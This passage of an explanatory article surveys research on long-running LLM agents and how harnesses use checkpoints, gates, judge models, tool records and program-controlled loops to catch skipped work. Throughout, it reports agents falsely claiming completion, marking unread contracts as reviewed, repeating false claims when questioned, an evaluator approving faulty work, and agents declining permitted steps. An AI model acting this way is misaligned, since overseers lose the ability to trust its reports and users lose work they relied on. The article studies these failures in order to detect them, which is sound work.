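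Sun and colleagues also recorded how often agents finished within their context limit. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, made the folding agent more accurate on both benchmarks but lowered its finish rate from 80.6% to 73.8% on the search questions and from 78.1% to 61.2% on the programming problems. Special training raised the rates to 93.5% and 96.2%.

Another of their experiments is closer to the contract review. They combined up to 50 questions into one task and allowed unlimited branches. Folding's advantage over keeping the full history grew with the number of questions, even though the full-history agent had a million-token limit. With 50 questions, the folding agent opened 32.6 branches on average, so some questions must have shared a branch or had none. The number of branches therefore doesn't show whether the agent worked on every question.

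*HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea without training. Its harness prompted GPT-4 Turbo to name a subgoal before acting. Once the model judged the subgoal complete, the harness replaced the detailed steps with a summary, which the model could expand again if necessary.

Across five tasks, including stacking blocks and changing a car tyre, the success rate rose from 21% to 42% and the average context shrank by 35%. Most of the gain in success came from the tyre task, which went from 10% to 60%, and the block task, which went from 30% to 60%. Success stayed at 50% in a task about moving objects between rooms. The tasks were limited to 30 steps, which is short by current standards.

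Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Success fell by 10 points when the agent couldn't reopen old details and by 30 points when it had no proper summaries. Removing both lowered success by 20 points, less than removing the summaries alone, which makes little sense unless random variation is large. The experiment supports keeping the original details available but can't show how much this helps.

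In HiAgent, each summary also includes the model's judgement of whether it reached the subgoal. If that judgement is wrong, folding hides the evidence against it, and an archive of the folded steps helps only if the agent has a reason to check them.

### Ten days and 47 resets

External records can keep an agent working through many context resets. At Salesforce, Nijkamp and colleagues had an agent reproduce a published reinforcement learning result over ten days, with a person attending about once a day. The main agent woke 211 times. Its context was reset 47 times, and after each reset it resumed from files.

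Their harness required that nothing exist only in a context. Each time the agent woke, it read its saved state, acted, and wrote the new state back. The harness did not let a session end until the agent had written this checkpoint. It also kept a journal that agents could add to but not delete from. If the journal was newer than the checkpoint, the agent had to trust the journal. The saved state included the source file for every number, so a later session could trace it.

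One failure shows why the harness enforced these rules itself. An agent that was supposed to watch a running job ended its turn before the job finished. Nijkamp and colleagues added a rule to every such agent's instructions, but the failure happened again. They then changed the harness to prevent an agent from stopping while its job was running, and the problem did not return.

The agent reproduced the published result, but this was a single run without a comparison, and Nijkamp and colleagues describe it as an existence proof. The harness also had reviewers and other safeguards, so the success can't be credited to the saved files alone.

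### How often to save

Saving progress takes time, but an agent that saves less often has to repeat more work after a failure. In 1974, John W. Young published a rule for balancing the time spent saving against the time spent repeating work.

Suppose each step fails with probability *p*, and saving takes as long as *c* steps. If the agent saves every *k* steps, saving adds *c*/*k* steps of work per step. After a failure, the agent returns to its last checkpoint and repeats *k*/2 steps on average, which adds *pk*/2 per step. The total is:

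extra work per step = c/k + pk/2

The first term falls as *k* grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

k = √(2c/p)

If *p* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.5, the agent should save every √(1 ÷ 0.01) = 10 steps. Saving and repeated work then add 10% to the job, or about 12 contracts in a review of 120. Saving after every contract would add 50.5%. The interval need not be exact, since saving every 5 or every 20 contracts would add only 12.5%.

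Updating one entry in a list takes far fewer tokens than half a step. If an update takes 50 tokens and a contract takes 2,500, *c* is about 0.02 and the best interval is two contracts. Updating after every contract raises the overhead from 2% to 2.5%, which is worthwhile because the record then never lags behind the work.

The formula assumes that *p* is small and that the agent notices each failure immediately. The second assumption holds for crashes but not for silent skips. Suppose an agent that saves every ten contracts marks contract 31 as reviewed without opening it. The checkpoint after contract 40 stores the false entry. If the harness crashes at contract 47, the agent resumes from that checkpoint with the false entry still in place. The compaction after contract 58 then removes the tool calls that would have exposed it. Saving more often would only store the false entry sooner, unless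 the harness checked it against the tool calls first.

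## Checking each step before the next

A harness can keep a false entry out of the saved record by checking each step before the agent moves on. Such a check is a gate if the agent can't continue, or declare the task finished, until it passes. How much a gate helps depends on the evidence it uses. To check the entry that marks contract 31 as reviewed, a harness could use four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

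| Evidence | Check on contract 31 | How a skip can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | Ask the agent whether it reviewed the contract | The agent repeats its false claim |
| A second model's reading of the trajectory | Ask another model whether the review looks complete | Confident wording misleads the second model |
| The tool record | Look for a call that opened the file | The agent opened the file but ignored the text |
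| The state of the environment | Compare the saved notice period with the contract | The agent missed a clause that the check doesn't cover |

### How much a check helps

Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of skipping each one. By the r^H law, it completes every step in 0.98^50, or 36%, of runs. Now suppose a check after each step catches 90% of skips, and the agent then does the work it missed. The chance that any given step stays skipped falls to 0.2%, and the agent completes every step in 0.998^50, or 90%, of runs.

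Checks also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly rejects 5% of the steps that the agent carried out, the agent unnecessarily repeats about 2.5 steps per run. That adds only 5% to the work, but nearly three quarters of the alarms are false, because the agent skips only one step per run on average. False alarms matter more if a person has to look into each one, or if repeating a step does harm, as when the agent pays an invoice twice.

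A single check at the end of the run could catch as many skipped steps as checking after each one, but by then other steps may depend on the missing one, and a compaction may have removed the evidence.

The calculation assumes that skips are independent, but agents in OverclaimBench often seemed to stop reading altogether. If an agent opens 90 of the 120 contracts and marks the other 30 as reviewed, a check that catches 90% of skips will flag 27 of them on average. The company would then have good reason to look at the other three itself. A check that consistently misses the same kind of skip is more dangerous, because it could pass all 30.

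### Relying on the agent's word

Many agent frameworks use the model's own signals to decide whether a run continues. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested how accurate such signals are on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They told agents to end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program worked out the true stage by replaying the conversation.

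Of 11 models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left out the tag. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always gave one. Their tags were right at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but at no more than 11.5% of checkpoints partway through a task. When the models that did worst mid-task gave a wrong tag, they usually gave one for a stage that had already passed, and 10% to 18% of the time they marked the task complete too early. After the researchers stripped the formatting around GPT-6 Astra's tags, the tags were always right mid-task but only 48.1% right after completion.

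Most of these errors understate progress, so they would waste work rather than hide skipped steps. But false claims of completion became common in a separate set of scripted tasks, where Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the last step and told the agent that another system would handle it. The share of responses that wrongly reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have meant only that their own part was done, but a harness that reads the tag can't distinguish the two cases.

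When the researchers directly questioned agents that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the claim. Greenblatt's models, by contrast, usually admitted at once that they had left instructions undone, so relying on a follow-up question would be risky without testing it on the model in use.

Wang and colleagues also measured what happens when a harness acts on these signals. Eight models attempted simulated tasks with two required steps, for a total of 576 runs under each rule:

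| What decides whether the run continues | Task completed | Stopped for a missing tag | Stopped by a premature claim | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Whether the model calls a tool | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The program, original prompt | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The program, revised prompt | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

The gate that read the tags ended far more runs over a missing tag than over a false one, and all of those runs still had work left. Two of the eight models accounted for 110 of the 131 stops, so the 22.7% figure is not typical of all the models.

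The last two rows show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. In both, the program tracked the task's state and prompted the agent to continue. The revised prompt also permitted the agent to use default values, as the simulated user already did under the other two rules. Without that permission, program control did no better than the tags, so the jump to 81.1% can't be credited to program control alone.

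### Asking a second model

Developers often have another model read the trajectory and judge whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well such judges detect false success on two benchmarks that check the final state of a database.

In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and some of them record "success" or "fail" when they stop. Advani examined 1,879 runs that failed the benchmark's tests and had a recorded status. The agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%. On those tasks, agents that wrongly recorded success typically stopped after fewer calls than agents that recorded failure.

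The 75.8% is a share of failed runs only. Advani left out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status, and two agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also old. In the customer-service runs from τ²-bench, which used newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the agent's closing message falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Across all the tasks, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

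Advani then gave 295 of the customer-service trajectories to five judge models with several different prompts. The score was the chance that a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.64, even when given the full task specification.

Regardless of the actual outcome, three judges rated trajectories that closed with confident phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale of 0 to 1, than trajectories in which the agent admitted a problem. But hiding the closing message raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the wording can't be the only problem.

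Advani reports that judges failed on AppWorld too, with a best score of 0.54, but this evidence is much weaker. All 200 runs had failed, and the score measured whether judges separated false claims of success from honest admissions of failure. A perfect judge would have called every run incomplete and scored about 0.5.

A simple classifier based on word patterns did better on the customer-service runs. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that each method rated most suspicious, it would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. Half of the classifier's alarms would be false. The classifier also depends on phrasing, since its accuracy fell sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An agent that learned to phrase its reports differently might get past it.

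These judges were older models that had to infer the outcome from a transcript. The judge's task in OverclaimBench was easier because a program had already listed the files the agent never touched. Developers who use a model to judge completion should probably give it such a list too.

### Matching claims to the tool record

In the contract review, a program could look for a tool call that returned text from contract 31 before it accepts the entry "reviewed". This check takes almost no compute and doesn't depend on the agent's wording. The program would also need access to subagents' calls, or it would reject entries for contracts that a subagent had read.

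Reports contain many claims that don't map so neatly onto one call. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, existing systems often record tool calls but do little to connect them to individual claims. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that tries to make this connection:

1. It copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without changing them.
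2. A model groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting data or running tests.
3. The model draws labelled links between them. A "supports" link runs from evidence to the claim it justifies, and a "checked_by" link runs from a result to the test that checked it.
4. A reviewer starts at a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original records.

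In one example, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. The first version passed the tests, but the agent later noticed that the function mishandled missing points, so it fixed the problem and added another test. The final status listed a single passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In the contract review, a reviewer could check whether a stated notice period has a source in the contract.

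A model infers the graph's groups and links and may get them wrong, so only the copied records are certain. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the graph as an aid to review and keep the records visible beside it. They present two case studies but don't measure how many unsupported claims a reviewer would catch, so LEDGER's benefit is plausible but unproven.

### Testing the result

A tool record shows what the agent did, but a test of the environment can show whether it worked. Anthropic built such tests into its March 2026 coding harness because agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. After a planner has written the specification, a generator and an evaluator work through it in sprints, each covering one feature:

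1. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means.
2. The generator builds the feature.
3. The evaluator operates the running application through a browser, as a user would, and also tests the server and database.
4. The evaluator scores the sprint on several criteria, each with a minimum. If any score is too low, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

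Agreeing on the criteria beforehand prevents the generator from redefining "done" to match what it has built. In a project to make a video-game editor, one sprint had 27 criteria.

At first, the evaluator tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic's developer read its logs, found judgements he disagreed with and revised its instructions. After several rounds of this, its grading seemed reasonable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Separating the evaluator from the generator helped mainly because it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator criticise its own work.

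The harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent given the same one-sentence prompt. The single agent's editor looked finished, but characters in the game responded to the controls only in the harness's version. This is one comparison, and the planner had also expanded the prompt into a 16-feature specification, so the result can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator after the build. Building a music program took about four hours and $124 in tokens. The evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound. Both are examples of skipped work that looks complete. A check that only looked for the record button's code would have passed.

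Anthropic also found that the evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, though it still helped with harder parts of a build. A check helps less when the agent rarely skips steps. In the earlier example, if the agent's chance of skipping a step falls from 2% to 0.1%, it completes all 50 steps in 95% of runs without any check. Adding the same check would raise that to 99.5% but still cause 2.5 needless repeats per run.

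An independent check might also discourage false claims. In the telecom tasks Advani studied, the simulated customer could inspect the device's state, and agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. But this was one domain with 15 such cases, and it differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways.

### Letting the program choose the next step

A developer can have a program choose which contract comes next, instead of checking whether the agent skipped one. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an ordinary program should control the order of steps, the repetition and the stopping point, and call the model only for work that needs judgement. The paper's example is a job to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. A three-line loop in a program visits all eight pages, whereas a model in charge of the job might fetch the first page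 twice, omit the fifth or stop early.

For the contract review, the program would open contract 1, put its text in a prompt, ask for a review, save the answer and go on to contract 2. A contract could stay unopened only if the program failed. Each call would also start with a short context because it wouldn't include the other contracts. The model could still write a careless review of a contract it had received in full.

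Qi and colleagues report that an agent built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.8% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier system, Holo3. These figures aren't comparable. The 86.8% covers only three types of task, while the other systems' overall scores appear to cover more. Holo3 beats plain Sonnet 4.6 by at most 4.1 points on any of the three types but by 8.3 points overall, which would be impossible if the overall score were an average of those three. It is fairer to compare the agent with plain Sonnet 4.6 on each type:

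| Type of task | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Sonnet 4.6 in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| Operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but Qi and colleagues didn't run a version that differed only in what controlled the loop. They also concede that open-ended research and other exploratory tasks may be better left to the model, because nobody can write the loop without knowing the steps in advance.

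### A million steps by voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Models had stopped before finishing this puzzle when they had to write out the whole solution. Here, a program made separate model calls for each move, supplying the current position, the previous move and the strategy.

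To correct errors, the program asked for the same move several times, until one answer had *k* more votes than any other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance of choosing the right move is therefore:

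probability of a correct step = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If *p* is 0.999, taking a single answer per move would almost certainly cause an error somewhere in the million steps. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%.

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Every move in the run was correct. The run took more than three million calls because each move required at least three. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

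Voting works when a model's errors are mostly random, so that several attempts rarely produce the same mistake. Even in this uniform puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Voting also adds no outside evidence, so if a model consistently overlooked price-increase clauses in appendices, its votes would agree and voting would not correct the error.

The method also needs tiny steps with answers that a program can compare exactly. The company could use it to extract a notice period from each contract, but three descriptions of "anything unusual" in a contract would rarely match. In the experiment, the program made a call for every move, so no agent could decide to stop early. The result is good evidence that a model can complete a very long, fully specified task when a program controls the sequence of steps, but the experiment didn't test whether voting prevents an agent from skipping steps.

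### When a gate blocks valid work

Many jobs don't follow a fixed order, because users change their minds partway through. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), a simulated user asks for the steps of a project out of order, cancels one and mentions finished steps again. The agent records a step by writing its completion code and a work-order number. An episode succeeds only if the agent does every valid step the user requests and nothing else. The agent should repeat a finished step only when the user orders it.

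The researchers varied how the task's state reached the agent. It saw only the conversation, an accurate checklist, or an instruction on each turn such as "blocked" or "execute now". In the strictest version, a gate also refused to record any step that was finished, cancelled or waiting for another. The success rates below are for ten-step projects, with 128 episodes per cell:

| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
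|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instructions | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instructions and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Showing the agent an accurate checklist on every turn wasn't enough. In one episode, the model restated the checklist's entry marking a step as done, then repeated the step. Qwen3-235B did better, at 70%, with a ledger it kept itself, which is encouraging for the progress files that many harnesses use.

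The 98% is weaker evidence about skipped steps than it looks, because the most common failure without a gate was repeating finished work. A gate can block repeated work, but it can't make an agent do a step that the agent leaves out. Zhang and colleagues examined 68 omissions that remained with the gate in place. In 35 of them, the gate wrongly blocked a valid step because the model that converted the project brief into rules made a mistake. In another 17, the agent declined a step it was free to do, and in 16 it wrote the wrong code or number.

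Small errors in interpreting requests also greatly reduced success. When the researchers reworded the user's messages, the component that matched each message to a step was right 97.6% of the time. Over a 44-turn episode, that meant about one misread message, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. In a different test, the gate had to determine from free text whether an action was due. With the smaller model, it blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of them valid, and success was 55%, compared with 63% using the record of the conversation alone.

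A gate can cause false reports. In 70 of the 86 cases where the gate refused to record the smaller model's work, the agent's message still read as if the work was done. Notifying the agent in the same turn eliminated these messages without lowering the success rate. Any gate that rejects a step should therefore notify the agent immediately and allow an appeal to a person when the gate's rules are wrong.

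### Steps that leave no evidence

Some steps, such as checking a proof already in the context, leave no evidence that a program can use to confirm they were done. A harness could require a written justification for every line of the proof, but a model could produce plausible justifications from memory without examining the lines.

Open-ended work is difficult because someone has to write the list of steps during the job, and a gate will pass a run that finishes every listed step even if the list is incomplete. Anthropic kept its planner because the generator attempted too little without one. But a planner can also omit steps, and an evaluator that tests only against the plan won't detect the omission.

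A gate can also pass a step that the agent only appeared to complete. OverclaimBench's lenient coverage test would make a poor gate, because one search that printed a distinctive line from each of the 120 contracts would satisfy it for every contract. A stricter gate could require the agent to quote each contract's notice clause, then check that the quotation appears in the file. The agent could still find the clause by searching, without reading the rest of the contract.

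When a program can't check the work, a person can read a random sample of it. If the agent neglected 30 of the 120 contracts, a sample of 12 would include at least one of them 97% of the time, but if it neglected only one, the sample would include that contract just 10% of the time. Sampling is therefore useful for detecting the large gaps that agents often leave, provided the agent's notes on each contract are detailed enough to show whether it really reviewed that contract.
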